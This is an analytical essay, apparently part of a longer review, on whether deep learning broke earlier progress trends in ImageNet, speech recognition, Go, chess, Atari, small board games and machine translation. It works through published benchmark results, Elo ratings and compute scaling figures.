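Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton (2012), in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, trained the whole system from raw pixels. Their network, now called AlexNet, has five convolutional layers. Each one slides small filters across the image, using the same weights at every position, so a filter that has learned to detect an edge can detect it anywhere. Three more layers combine the results into a probability for each category. The network has 60 million adjustable numbers, too many to fit in one graphics processor's memory, so the team split it across two. Training took five to six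 days.

Yann LeCun had already used convolutional networks to read handwritten digits in the 1990s. The main changes since then were more labelled data and faster graphics processors, along with some better training techniques. Krizhevsky and colleagues enlarged their training set with shifted and mirrored copies of the images. They also switched off random units during training, a method called dropout, to stop the network from memorising its examples.

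AlexNet's error rate was 16.4%, against 26.2% for the runner-up. The table lists the winning results and gives log error in base 2, so an improvement of 1 means half as many errors.

| Year | Winner | Top-5 error | Log error | Gain over previous year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | NEC | 28.2% | 1.83 | – |
| 2011 | Xerox | 25.8% | 1.95 | 0.13 |
| 2012 | AlexNet | 16.4% | 2.61 | 0.65 |
| 2013 | Clarifai | 11.7% | 3.10 | 0.49 |
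| 2014 | GoogLeNet | 6.7% | 3.90 | 0.80 |
| 2015 | ResNet | 3.57% | 4.81 | 0.91 |
| 2016 | Trimps-Soushen | 2.99% | 5.06 | 0.26 |
| 2017 | SENet | 2.25% | 5.47 | 0.41 |

Measured in log error, the gains of 2014 and 2015 were both larger than AlexNet's. The pattern looks more like a faster pace of improvement that began in 2012 and lasted until 2015 than a single leap in 2012. A line that changes slope fits log error from 2010 to 2016 better than the roughly straight line with a break in 2012 that Constantin described. Errors halved about every 16 months between 2012 and 2015, while at the 2010–2011 pace a halving would have taken nearly eight years.

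The pace quickened partly because of better methods and partly because AlexNet's success drew more people to convolutional networks. The contest attracted 24 teams in 2013, more than in the previous three years combined, and 36 in 2014. By 2014, nearly all the teams used convolutional networks.

### The slower record on MNIST

MNIST, the set of handwritten digits that LeCun helped create, has a longer record. Constantin gives a best error rate of 0.7–0.8% in 1998, 0.4% within five years, 0.39% within ten, 0.23% within fifteen and 0.21% within twenty. Progress also slowed when measured in log error, so the slowdown is not just a side effect of accuracy approaching 100%. The error rate almost halved in the first five years and then took at least another ten to halve again, although computers became much faster over that time.

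MNIST cannot show whether deep learning broke a trend, because the best programs of 1998 were already convolutional networks. Its test set is also too small to measure later progress well. It has 10,000 digits, so lowering the error rate from 0.23% to 0.21% means getting two more digits right, and some of the digits that programs still get wrong are hard for people to read.

### The size of the break in images

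AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* measured AlexNet's improvement in years of progress at the earlier rate. The winning error rate fell by 2.4 percentage points between 2010 and 2011. AlexNet cut it by another 9.4 points the next year, equal to 3.9 years of progress. Subtracting the year that had passed leaves a discontinuity of about three years. The same calculation gives four years in log error and six in inverse error (the average number of images per mistake). All three are well short of AI Impacts' ten-year threshold.

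This seems to contradict the usual account, in which AlexNet was an obvious break. Constantin called deep learning a clear discontinuity in image recognition, and Russakovsky and colleagues called 2012 a turning point. AlexNet's lead was not due to luck, since the 99.9% confidence intervals for error rate run from 16.0% to 16.8% for AlexNet and from 25.7% to 26.7% for the runner-up.

The disagreement comes largely from the earlier trend, which AI Impacts had to estimate from just two results. A line through two points says nothing about how much the pace varies from year to year. And 2011 may have been an unusually good year for the older methods, because in 2012 the best of them did slightly worse than the 2011 winner. If we estimate their pace from 2010 to 2012 instead, and compare AlexNet with the best older method of the same year, the jump looks about three times larger:

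| Measure | AI Impacts, using 2010–2011 | Using older methods to 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate | 3 years | 10 years |
| Log error | 4 years | 13 years |
| Inverse error | 6 years | 17 years |

A single additional year of data is enough to move AlexNet from well below the ten-year threshold to at or above it.

The organisers also replaced about a third of the categories in 2011 and another 90 in 2012, so the yearly results do not come from quite the same test. Krizhevsky and colleagues also ran their network on the 2010 test images, where the error rate was 28.2% for the 2010 winner, 25.7% for the best result published afterwards, and 17.0% for their network. AI Impacts' method gives a jump of two and a half to five years on these figures, close to its original answer. The changes in categories therefore affect the estimate much less than the choice of baseline does.

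AlexNet was far better than any other method available in 2012 by any reasonable measure. Whether it arrived many years ahead of the earlier trend is unknown, because two or three contests are too few to establish that trend. The case for a lasting change of pace is stronger, since the results of 2013, 2014 and 2015 all beat the old rate of improvement by a wide margin.

### The same test for speech

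Speech has a longer record, but it doesn't give a single earlier trend either. In log error, the improvement that Seide and colleagues measured, from 27.4% to 18.5%, is 0.57 of a halving. How many years of progress that represents depends on the period we compare it with:

| Earlier period | Change in error rate | Halvings per year | Size of the 2011 gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1995–2004, different calls | 43% to 15.2% | 0.17 | 3.4 years |
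| 1998–2000, same calls | 30.0% to 25.4% | 0.12 | 4.7 years |
| 2003–2004, same calls (best 2003 system, then IBM) | 20.4% to 16.1% | 0.34 | 1.7 years |

The gain is smaller than ten years of progress by any of these measures. At the 1995–2004 rate of progress, it equals 2.9 years in raw error and 3.7 in inverse error, so the choice of unit matters less here than it did for images. Compared with the years after 2004, almost any improvement would look very large, because the rate of progress in those years was close to zero.

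That makes "deep learning broke the trend in speech" true of the plateau and doubtful for the longer record. IBM's error rate on the 2003 test calls was 16.1% in 2004 and 8.0% in 2017, a single halving in about 13 years. If errors had kept falling after 2004 at the pace of 1998 to 2000, the rate would have reached about 5.5% by 2017. Deep networks had restarted progress, but they had not yet made up for the lost time. (That level was still within human reach, since very careful transcribers get down to 4.1–4.5% on the 2003 calls.)

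One reasonable objection to this comparison is that early gains in any field may be easier, and perhaps no method could have sustained the pace of the 1990s. If the older systems had reached their limit at around 15%, the plateau is the right baseline and the break was large. The evidence for a limit is mostly that nobody got past it, but fewer people seem to have been trying in those years.

### What more compute would have done for the older methods

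Deep networks used more compute than the methods they replaced, which may explain part of each jump in performance. Nobody settled the question by giving the older systems the same compute and tuning them just as carefully, so the available results allow only rough estimates of how much the extra compute contributed.

Compute alone could explain AlexNet's jump in image recognition, if we assume that all the progress of older methods came from compute and that computers doubled in speed every two years. Older methods would then have needed about six times more compute to match AlexNet at their 2010–2011 pace of improvement, or about 80 times more at their slower 2010–2012 pace. A pair of graphics processors could plausibly supply much of that increase. In 2016, Xiong and colleagues found that graphics processors ran Microsoft's speech networks 10 to 100 times faster than CPUs.

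The assumptions are very generous to the older methods, though, because much of their progress came from better hand-designed features. Faster hardware alone helped them little. The University of Amsterdam's team trained the classifier in its 2011 object-location system on a graphics processor, and the team's top-5 error for naming objects that year was 31.0%, five percentage points higher than the winner's. More compute lets a program use longer lists of features or train its classifier for longer, but it does not improve the features. A network that learns its features from the images can use extra compute at every stage. Krizhevsky and colleagues expected their results to improve with just faster processors and larger datasets.

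More data helped older methods too, at least over a small range. In ImageNet's separate contest for locating objects, the organisers enlarged the training set between 2013 and 2014. A system from Amsterdam that relied mostly on hand-designed features gained 3.7 points of average precision from the change, and a network-based system from Berkeley gained 3.1. Improvements to the Amsterdam method added another 5.8 points that year.

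For speech, IBM's work under EARS gives a more direct estimate. Its 2004 system had an error rate of 16.1%, compared with 20.4% for the most accurate system of 2003. The improvement came from about ten times more training data together with better methods. If the data accounted for the whole improvement, and each further tenfold increase would have brought the same proportional gain, Gaussian mixtures would have needed about 46 times more data to match the improvement from the deep network in 2011. Better methods certainly contributed, so the real figure would be higher. Training compute grows roughly in proportion to the amount of data, so it would also have had to increase at least 46 times. This estimate extrapolates well beyond the range of a single comparison, but it suggests that the network brought a real gain in efficiency.

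Whether deep networks also gained more from each additional hour of speech is less clear. When Xiong and colleagues increased the training data for one network from 300 hours to 2,000, its error rate fell from 10.0% to 8.6% on Switchboard and from 19.2% to 14.8% on CallHome. At those rates, ten times as much data would cut errors by about 17% and 27%. The equivalent figure for Gaussian mixtures between 2003 and 2004 was 21%, which lies between the two. Deep Speech 2's errors fell by 40% per tenfold increase, but Baidu measured this on different recordings and with a design that had to learn more from the data. In conversational speech, the switch to deep networks looks more like a one-time drop in error rates than a change in the returns to data.

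Among the networks, extra compute brought small and uneven gains. Microsoft's most compute-intensive design took 50 times more processing per hour of training audio than a plain deep network, and made 16% fewer errors on Switchboard. A recurrent network, which reads the audio in order and carries information forward, made 13% fewer errors with less than twice the plain network's processing. IBM spent about 80 days on four graphics devices training a convolutional network that reached an error rate of 7.6%, while a recurrent one trained for two weeks on a single device reached 7.2%. Combining the networks lowered the error rate to 6.7%, so the convolutional one still helped. These designs differ in too many ways to give a scaling exponent, but they show that attributing the falling error rates simply to more compute would be misleading.

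Gains in image recognition after 2012 also came from both more compute and better designs. Winning networks grew from AlexNet's eight layers to ResNet's 152, and the added compute surely helped, but by 2019 researchers could match AlexNet's accuracy with 44 times less training compute. Constantin's conclusion that image recognition has sublinear returns to compute rests largely on a Baidu experiment with multiple graphics processors rather than on the contest results, which don't separate the two effects.

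### ImageNet after 2017

The contest's organisers ended its classification track after 2017, when the winning error rate was 2.25%. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), a textbook, says the contest had essentially served its purpose as a benchmark by then. The lowest human error rate in Russakovsky and colleagues' study was 5.1%, from a person who had practised on hundreds of images before labelling 1,500.

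People without that practice do much worse. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet image classification* (AI Impacts, 2020) reports a median error rate of 19% for five volunteers who tried the task. AlexNet was the first contest entry to beat that level, and programs passed the trained annotator only three years later, in 2015. Five volunteers and one expert are a small sample for setting a human standard, and people don't normally sort photographs into 1,000 categories, many of them dog breeds. Still, the comparison shows that programs crossed this range of human skill quickly, after taking at least 14 years to reach it.

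The benchmark is less useful now because of its labels, not sampling error. With 100,000 test images, even the difference between error rates of 2.25% and 2.5% is too large to be chance. But when a program rarely makes a clear mistake, a larger share of its recorded errors comes from photographs that are mislabelled or that show several objects and have only one official answer. A better program may then score no higher, while one that has learned the labellers' habits does. Researchers who still use ImageNet mostly count only a program's first guess, which leaves more room for improvement, but the best models had reached about 91% on that measure by 2022. Ambiguous labels distort this measure more, because a program gets no credit for naming the right object second.

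## Deep learning in Go, chess and Atari games, 2013 to the present

*Performance Trends in AI* found no clear sign that deep learning had beaten the earlier trend in strategy games. Constantin published this conclusion in January 2017, ten months after DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo defeated Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles. The conclusion has held up well for chess, but for Go it was already doubtful when it was published and very hard to defend by the end of 2017.

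### AlphaGo's two networks

The strongest Go programs of 2015 used Monte Carlo tree search, which wastes computation on bad moves and evaluates positions from the noisy results of quick playouts. Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, trained one network to select promising moves and another to evaluate positions.

The policy network takes in the board as a 19×19 image and gives every legal move a probability. It first learned to predict the moves of strong amateurs from about 30 million positions, and predicted 57% of unseen moves correctly, compared with 44% for the best network from any other group. A copy then played earlier versions of itself, and training made the winner's moves more likely. Without looking ahead, this copy won 85% of its games against the Go program Pachi, which ran 100,000 playouts per move.

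The value network estimates who will win from a given position. The first version memorised whole games, because successive positions differ by one stone and share a result. Its error was 0.19 on the training games and 0.37 on new ones. The team then had the policy network play 30 million games against itself and trained the value network on one position from each, which reduced the error on new positions to 0.23, about the same as in training. One run of the value network was almost as accurate as averaging many playouts by the policy network, and took 15,000 times less computation.

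At each step of the search, AlphaGo follows the move a with the highest value of

Q(a) + c·P(a)·√N / (1 + N(a)),

where Q(a) is the average result of the move so far, P(a) its probability according to the policy network, N(a) the number of times the search has tried it, N the total over all moves, and c a constant. An untried move with a probability of 40% starts with 40 times the bonus of a move with 1%. If the two look equally good otherwise, the search tries the first about 39 times before the second gets a turn. On reaching a new position, AlphaGo takes half its estimate from the value network and half from one fast playout, then updates the averages along the path. It finally plays the move that the search has tried most often.

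On one machine with 48 ordinary processors (CPUs) and 8 graphics processors (GPUs), the program had an Elo rating of 1,457 with playouts alone. Adding the policy network raised the rating to 2,416, and adding the value network as well raised it to 2,890. Crazy Stone, the best rival program, was rated 1,929.

### What more processors added

Silver and colleagues also measured AlphaGo's rating on different amounts of hardware, at two seconds a move. In the first six rows below, the number of search threads (lines of search running at once) varies on the 8-GPU machine. In the other rows, the number of GPUs varies.

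| What increased | Elo before and after | Elo per doubling |
|---|---|---|
| Threads, 1 to 2 | 2,203 to 2,393 | 190 |
| Threads, 2 to 4 | 2,393 to 2,564 | 171 |
| Threads, 4 to 8 | 2,564 to 2,665 | 101 |
| Threads, 8 to 16 | 2,665 to 2,778 | 113 |
| Threads, 16 to 32 | 2,778 to 2,867 | 89 |
| Threads, 32 to 40 | 2,867 to 2,890 | 71 |
| GPUs, 1 to 2 | 2,181 to 2,738 | 557 |
| GPUs, 2 to 4 | 2,738 to 2,850 | 112 |
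| GPUs, 4 to 8 | 2,850 to 2,890 | 40 |
| GPUs, 8 to 64 (move to many machines) | 2,890 to 2,937 | 16 |
| GPUs, 64 to 112 | 2,937 to 3,079 | 176 |
| GPUs, 112 to 176 | 3,079 to 3,140 | 94 |
| GPUs, 176 to 280 | 3,140 to 3,168 | 42 |

Beyond 4 threads or 2 GPUs, AlphaGo gained less than 120 Elo points per doubling, the gain needed to double the odds of winning. The one exception, from 64 to 112 GPUs, is partly an artefact of changes in the number of search threads. The move to many machines cut the threads from 40 to 12, and the resulting 64-GPU version won only 52% of its games against the single machine. The step to 112 GPUs then doubled the threads to 24.

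From 2 GPUs to 280, the gain averages 60 points per doubling, so the odds of winning grew roughly as the square root of the hardware. The Deep Blue team had planned on the same gain per doubling for chess. The gain from each individual step is uncertain, especially the last, where the 280-GPU version won 53% of its games against the 176-GPU version, with a 95% range of 39% to 67%.

### The dispute over the trend

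In October 2015 AlphaGo beat Fan Hui, the European champion, by five games to none. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, argued soon afterwards that this was less surprising than it seemed. The largest version of AlphaGo used 280 GPUs and 1,920 CPUs, far more than any earlier Go program had reported, and 15 to 20 people had worked on it. He also pointed out that the programmer Hiroshi Yamashita had extrapolated the trend in computer Go in 2011 and predicted superhuman play in four years, which was about a year off. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who works on AI risk at the research institute MIRI, instead thought AlphaGo was at least a decade ahead of the trend.

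The figure of a decade comes from Silver and colleagues, who wrote that people had thought a win over a professional was at least that far away. That is a statement about expectations, and the actual trend gives a less definite answer. The AlphaGo that played Fan Hui, on 176 GPUs, was 1,211 points above Crazy Stone, and the single-machine version was 961 points above it. How many years of progress this represents depends on the unit:

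| Earlier rate of progress | One machine | 176 GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| 84 Elo a year | 11 years | 14 years |
| One stone a year, at 230 Elo per stone | 4 years | 5 years |
| One stone a year, at 150 Elo per stone | 6 years | 8 years |

Thompson and colleagues calculated the average of 84 Elo points a year from data that start in the 1970s and include AlphaGo itself. Silver's team equated one amateur rank, roughly one stone, with 230 points. The figure of 150 points per stone comes from their handicap games, in which a four-stone start raised Crazy Stone's rating by about 600 points. AlphaGo therefore exceeds AI Impacts' ten-year threshold when measured in Elo but not in stones. Four to eight years is probably the fairer estimate for 2015, because the old records are mostly in ranks and stones.

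Hardware explains less of AlphaGo's 1,211-point lead over Crazy Stone than Brundage's argument suggests. The big cluster contributed only 250 of those points. If Crazy Stone gained 100 points per doubling of compute, it would have needed about 800 times more compute to match even AlphaGo's single machine. Crazy Stone ran on 32 CPUs. If we count each GPU as 100 CPUs, the top of the range that Microsoft's speech researchers reported, the single machine had about 26 times as much compute. Even with that generous assumption, hardware covers fewer than five of the nearly ten doublings needed. Running Crazy Stone on a comparable cluster, as Brundage suggested, would have been a better test. AlphaGo also needed about a month of training on 50 GPUs, which the old trend in playing hardware doesn't include.

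Brundage also observed that other programs had started using neural networks before AlphaGo appeared. An experimental version of Zen briefly reached 7 dan on the KGS server, and Facebook's darkforest gained two or three ranks within months. This counts against the idea that one company leapt ahead on its own, but it strengthens the case that deep learning moved the whole field off its earlier trend.

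The size of the team helps explain why the jump came when it did. The jump was still just as large a departure from the earlier trend, although a forecaster might have foreseen that a large company would eventually try.

Yamashita's forecast is the best evidence for continuity, but as Brundage himself noted, progress slowed after 2011. Someone repeating the exercise in early 2015 would probably have picked a later date. AlphaGo then returned Go programs to roughly the level the 2011 trend had predicted, much as deep networks ended the plateau in speech recognition. One successful forecast is also weak evidence when nobody has counted the forecasts that failed. A reader of Astral Codex Ten objected that, after the fact, someone can always find a metric on which AlphaGo fits a straight line. The best protection against this is to use a trend published beforehand, such as Grace's 2013 estimate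 of one stone a year.

### AlphaGo Zero

Later versions of AlphaGo made the case for a break much stronger. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, introduced AlphaGo Zero, which starts from random play and learns only from games against itself. It uses one network for both moves and values, and doesn't use playouts. For each position in a self-play game, it runs a search that usually finds better moves than the network alone. Training then adjusts the network to predict the search's choice and the eventual winner, so the next search starts from better guesses.

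| Program | Date | Elo | Hardware in play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crazy Stone | 2015 | 1,929 | 32 CPUs |
| AlphaGo Fan | October 2015 | 3,144 | 176 GPUs |
| AlphaGo Lee | March 2016 | 3,739 | 48 TPUs |
| AlphaGo Master | January 2017 | 4,858 | 4 TPUs |
| AlphaGo Zero | October 2017 | 5,185 | 4 TPUs |

(TPUs are Google's own chips for neural networks.) AlphaGo Master is a close relative of Zero that also used human games and hand-designed inputs.

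Go ratings rose by more than 3,200 Elo points in two years. That equals 14 stones at 230 points each, while the old trend would have given two. The ratings may be inflated, because they come largely from AlphaGo versions playing each other. Testing Stockfish versions against each other widened the rating gaps between them by about two-thirds. Reducing the Go gain to match still leaves eight or nine stones, or more than 20 years of progress at 84 Elo a year. The break is therefore around AI Impacts' threshold when measured in stones and well past it when measured in Elo.

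Much of this gain came from better network design. The team trained four networks on the same set of games and gave each the same thinking time. Residual layers, which add their input to their output to make very deep networks easier to train, raised the rating by over 600 points. Merging the policy and value networks raised it by about 600 more. Together, the two changes added as many points as AlphaGo's original lead over Crazy Stone.

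Much of the compute moved from playing to training, which the falling hardware column leaves out. AlphaGo Zero's first training run took three days and 4.9 million games, with 1,600 simulations for each move. At 150 moves a game, that is more than a trillion simulations. The final version, trained for 40 days, was rated 3,055 when playing the network's first choice without any search. That is within 90 points of the AlphaGo that used 176 GPUs to beat Fan Hui.

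Yudkowsky saw these results as support for his side of a long argument with the economist Robin Hanson over whether AI progress comes in large local jumps. In *Eliezer Yudkowsky on AlphaGo's Wins* (2016), he had argued that a big insight makes a bigger jump when more hardware is already available to run it. In MIRI's *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* (2017), he added that discarding centuries of human Go knowledge had improved the program. Hanson replied on Overcoming Bias that large lumps of innovation are rare and that most gains come from many small ones. Go is a good example of a large lump, but a single game is weak evidence of how common they are.

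Yudkowsky also suggested that programs had been level with the best humans for about a week in January 2016. He partly withdrew his analysis after AlphaGo lost its fourth game to Lee Sedol. Programs took far longer to cross the whole human range. Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, estimates that they took more than 30 years to go from beginner to superhuman play.

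### Chess engines with neural networks

Deep learning did poorly in chess at first. Matthew Lai's *Giraffe* (2015) describes an engine that learned to score positions with a neural network and played at the level of an International Master on an ordinary PC. Constantin gives it a rating of 2,412, similar to engines of the late 1990s and roughly 1,000 points below the best engines of its time. Giraffe searched less than ten times slower than these top engines, which would lower its rating by about 240 points given the historical relationship between speed and rating. The rest of the gap must come from weaker search methods or worse judgement of positions.

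Lai later worked on AlphaZero, which applies a more general version of AlphaGo Zero's method to chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess). *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) reports that AlphaZero overtook Stockfish after four hours of training. It took so little time because 5,000 TPUs were generating the games, and one TPU would have taken more than two years.

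In a 100-game match against Stockfish, AlphaZero won 28 games, drew 72 and lost none. A score of 64% means a lead of 100 Elo points, or about two years of progress at the old rate. Stockfish was the 2016 champion version and ran on 64 threads, but it had only one gigabyte of memory for positions it had already searched, so the lead over the best possible Stockfish was probably smaller. Frequent draws, however, reduce the measured gap. In shogi, where only two of the 100 games were drawn, AlphaZero beat the champion program Elmo by 90 wins to 8, a lead of about 400 points.

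AlphaZero examined 80,000 chess positions a second, against Stockfish's 70 million. It also gained more than Stockfish from extra thinking time, which surprised programmers who thought that chess needed alpha-beta search. Leela Chess Zero, a volunteer project that copied AlphaZero's method, beat Stockfish 53.5 to 46.5 in the final of the 2019 Top Chess Engine Championship. That score corresponds to a lead of about 24 Elo points.

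In 2020 Stockfish's developers combined the two approaches by adding a neural network to its fast alpha-beta search. The network was small enough to score millions of positions a second on an ordinary processor. In the developers' own tests, the new version gained roughly 80 to 100 Elo points. That is again about two years of progress, or less, because tests between versions of the same engine exaggerate differences in strength.

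The long-run rate of improvement in chess engines hardly changed. Princeton CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 3* (2018) put Stockfish's rating at around 3,400 and the historical rate of improvement at 50 points a year. Thompson and colleagues give a rating of 3,547 for July 2021, a rise of about 42 points a year from the 2018 figure. hippke's comparison of Stockfish versions from 2013 and 2021 gives 47 points a year on the broader rating list. These lists use different opponents and conditions, so the small differences mean little, but none shows a sharp acceleration.

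Neural networks could have contributed to progress in chess even if ratings kept rising at the same rate. Ken Regan, a computer scientist who studies errors in chess, estimated that perfect play would rate about 3,600. Based on that estimate, Princeton CITP expected growth in ratings to level off within a couple of years. If the older methods were nearing their limit, neural networks may have kept ratings rising steadily for longer, but nobody knows how far Stockfish would have improved without them.

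### Atari scores without an earlier trend

DeepMind's Atari programs learned dozens of video games from the screen image, with one network design for all of them. To compare games with different scoring systems, researchers use a human-normalised score:

(program's score − random play's score) / (human tester's score − random play's score).

If random play scores 10 points, the human tester 110 and the program 310, the result is 300%. A program at 0% does no better than random play, and the percentage often has no practical upper limit.

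The average across Atari games depends heavily on whether researchers use the median or the mean. By Brundage's account, the median in early 2016 was well above 100%, while the mean was around 600% because very high scores in a few games pulled it up. He had plotted a curve that looked exponential, and Constantin suggested that it might be a straight line in Elo. That conversion is doubtful because Elo points measure the odds of beating an opponent, whereas tripling an Atari score may mean surviving three times as long in one game and finding a single bonus in another.

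Atari also has no earlier trend for deep learning to break. Q-learning, the method behind DeepMind's first Atari programs, dates from 1989, but the Arcade Learning Environment, which turned the games into a shared benchmark, appeared only in 2012, a year before deep networks were applied to them. Constantin was right to call the case ambiguous, and later results can't resolve it because they don't show how fast earlier methods were improving.

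Returns to compute are hard to measure here too. Neumann and Gros mention a study that trained networks of different sizes on Atari games, but they didn't think it could support a scaling law because it covered few sizes and trained each only once.

### Experiments on smaller board games

Small board games take so little compute that researchers can train hundreds of players under the same conditions, which isn't feasible with DeepMind's record-setting programs. Jones trained about 200 AlphaZero-style networks to play Hex on boards from 3×3 to 9×9, using about 500 GPU-hours in total. Each step up in board size multiplied the training compute needed for perfect play by seven, so a 9×9 board took more than 100,000 times as much as a 3×3 one. Results on the small boards predicted those on the larger boards well, and the predictions improved as Jones included more sizes. Performance rose smoothly,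 without jumps that might suggest a new insight.

At Jones's rate, training a program with ten times more compute lets it search with fifteen times less. This reduces total compute if the program would otherwise use more than about 9.6 times its training compute in play, because the extra training uses nine times the original amount and saves fourteen-fifteenths of the compute used in play. More training therefore makes sense for a program that will play millions of games, while one that will play only a handful should search more instead. Jones at first found it odd that training and search were so easy to exchange, but he attributes this to search having to improve the move in only one position, while training has to improve play in all of them.

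Neumann and Gros found that playing strength in both Connect Four and Pentago grew as about N^0.88, where N is the number of network parameters, when training was long enough. They also found that strength grew as C^0.55, where C is training compute. Setting the two equal gives the best network size for a given amount of compute, N ∝ C^(0.55/0.88), or about C^0.63, so with ten times more compute the network should be about four times larger. The networks in AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero were much smaller than this relationship suggests. If Go follows the same rule, which nobody has shown, DeepMind could have got stronger play from the same compute by training larger networks for less time.

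Larger networks can also make play worse. In *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, Neumann and Gros (2024) found that AlphaZero agents playing checkers and Oware, an African board game, improved with network size up to a point and then abruptly declined. Oware agents trained with different settings reached higher ratings, so the improvement did not stop because play had become perfect.

Their explanation is based on how often each position comes up. In Connect Four and Pentago, the nth most common position appears about 1/n^α times as often as the most common one, with α between 0.8 and 1. The most frequent positions are early ones, and networks learn frequent positions best. But games of Oware and checkers tend to converge on a small set of endings, so some late positions are also very common. The larger networks got better at these endings and worse at the early positions that decide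 more games. The evidence is a correlation across four games, so the cause could be something else. Even so, the result is a good reason not to extend a power law far beyond the network sizes that researchers have tested.

### Why Go jumped and chess did not

Chess programs had a formula for scoring positions and Go programs did not, which probably explains the difference between the two games. According to *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning and games, Go programs had to learn how to score positions from game records or self-play, so a network that could do this was far more useful in Go. In data from Thompson and colleagues, compute explains 88% of the variation in chess ratings but only 49% in Go, which fits this account because it leaves more room for changes in method to affect Go ratings.

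Constantin's statement that deep learning did not beat the trend in strategy games now roughly holds for chess but not for Go. Go programs were at least several years ahead of their earlier trend in 2015 and considerably further ahead in 2017. Chess gained a stronger kind of engine but kept improving at close to its old rate.

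## The 2017 case for sublinear returns, and its correction

In January 2017, Sarah Constantin compared several fields, including strategy games. For each field, she asked whether deep learning had beaten the earlier trend, then used much of the same data to judge how performance responds to processing power.

| Field | Did deep learning beat the earlier trend? | Returns to processing power |
|---|---|---|
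| Image recognition | Yes | Sublinear |
| Speech recognition | Yes | No verdict |
| Chess and Go | No | Linear |
| Atari games | Unclear, with no earlier results to compare | Linear |
| Machine translation | Unclear, because the scores differ | Probably sublinear |
| Other language tasks | No | Probably sublinear |

The last column mixes units. Constantin converted Elo ratings into odds of winning before calling the returns in games linear, but she measured image recognition by accuracy. She had noticed that exponential growth in AlphaGo's hardware brought only linear or slower gains in Elo, so returns in games are also sublinear when measured in Elo points. Even when measured in odds, AlphaGo's performance grew more like the square root of its hardware than in proportion to it.

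She had no measurements of the compute used by language programs. Scores seemed to rise by about the same amount each year while computers got exponentially faster, so she inferred that each further unit of compute improved scores less. That follows only if the programs were using the faster computers. She said she was not very confident in this inference.

### Translation before and after neural networks

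Researchers often score machine translation with BLEU, which measures how many sequences of words a translation shares with one or more human translations of the same text. The usual version is

BLEU = b · (p₁·p₂·p₃·p₄)^(1/4),

where p₁ is the share of single words in the machine's output that also appear in a human version, p₂ the share of two-word sequences, and so on. The factor b is a penalty for output that is too short. Scores run from 0 to 1. A correct translation gets a low score if its wording differs from the human ones, and some texts allow many more good wordings than others, so scores on different tests are hard to compare.

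Constantin compared the top scores from two evaluations by the US standards agency and saw no improvement. In the evaluation by NIST (2008), the best systems scored 0.48 for Arabic to English and 0.32 for Chinese to English. In 2012 the best scores on new documents were 0.41 and 0.32. (She also gives 0.32 for Urdu in 2008, but the best Urdu score was 0.23.)

The test had changed, however. NIST's *Official Release of Results* (2012) also includes scores on an older set of documents, which teams had to delete after each evaluation so that they couldn't tune their systems to it:

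| Team and source language | 2008 | 2009 | 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBN, Arabic | 0.419 | 0.438 | 0.495 |
| University of Southern California, Arabic | 0.403 | 0.430 | 0.455 |
| BBN, Chinese | 0.306 | 0.315 | 0.329 |
| National Research Council Canada, Chinese | 0.248 | 0.281 | 0.337 |
| University of Southern California, Chinese | 0.299 | 0.323 | 0.319 |

BBN's 2012 Arabic system scored 0.495 on the old documents and 0.409 on the new ones, a bigger difference than the apparent decline since 2008. Translation was therefore improving before neural networks became the dominant method, and the flat trend comes from comparing an easier test with a harder one. It is less clear how fast the best systems improved, because Google led in 2008 and did not take part in 2012.

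Google's translation systems at the time were phrase-based. They translated short runs of words using a table learned from human translations, then looked for the most fluent arrangement. *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (2016) describes a replacement in which one deep network reads the whole sentence and another writes the translation piece by piece. On a standard test from 2014, a combination of eight such models scored 0.412 for English to French and 0.263 for English to German. Phrase-based systems scored 0.370 and 0.207 respectively, and some earlier networks had scored only 0.315 and 0.165.

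On the same test, neural networks clearly improved BLEU scores, which Constantin had doubted. But the phrase-based results dated from 2014, so some of the gain is two years of ordinary progress. Between 2008 and 2012, the best score among the returning teams rose by about 0.008 a year for Chinese and 0.019 for Arabic. At those rates, Google's gains equal two to seven years of progress, or zero to five after subtracting the two years that had passed. This comparison is rough because BLEU points aren't equivalent across languages, but the jump looks similar in size to the one in speech.

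Human ratings showed a larger gain. Fluent speakers rated translations from 0 to 6. For English to Spanish, Google's old system averaged 4.89, its new neural network 5.43 and human translators 5.50, so the network closed 87% of the gap between the old system and human translators. Across six language directions, it closed between 58% and 87% of the gap. Constantin described this as ratings 60–87% better, which overstates the result, because the English-to-Spanish rating rose by only 11%.

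A higher BLEU score did not always mean a higher human rating. A final round of training to improve BLEU raised the French score from 0.404 to 0.412, while the human rating fell from 4.46 to 4.44.

### Analogies, answers and paraphrases

The other language evidence came from lists of the best results on standard tasks, kept by the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL).

| Task | Best method without deep learning | Best neural network by the end of 2016 |
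|---|---|---|
| SAT analogies | 56.1%, Latent Relational Analysis, 2006 | None listed |
| Finding the sentence that answers a question | 0.709, a model of word meanings, 2013 | 0.780, a convolutional network, 2016 |
| Recognising paraphrases | 80.4%, matrix factorization, 2013 | 78.6%, two networks, 2015 |

ACL's *SAT Analogy Questions (State of the art)* lists results on 374 questions from the US college admission test. One question asks which of five pairs of words is related in the same way as "mason" and "stone", and the answer is "carpenter" and "wood". Accuracy rose from 35% for a 2001 method to 56.1% for a 2006 method, close to the average college applicant's 57%. The 2006 method compared pairs of words by the phrases that connect them in a large body of text. Nobody beat it in the next ten years, so Constantin's description of roughly linear improvement up to the present fits only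 the early part of the record. The list also can't show how well deep learning would have done, because none of the methods on it used a deep network.

In the question-answering task, a program ranks candidate sentences by how likely each is to contain the answer. The score is 1 if every correct sentence ranks above every wrong one, and ½ if the only correct sentence ranks second. ACL's *Question Answering (State of the art)* shows a large jump from 0.427 for a 2005 method to 0.603 for a 2007 one, long before deep learning. The best score in 2013 was 0.709 and the first deep-learning entry, in 2014, scored 0.711, a meaningless difference with 100 test questions.

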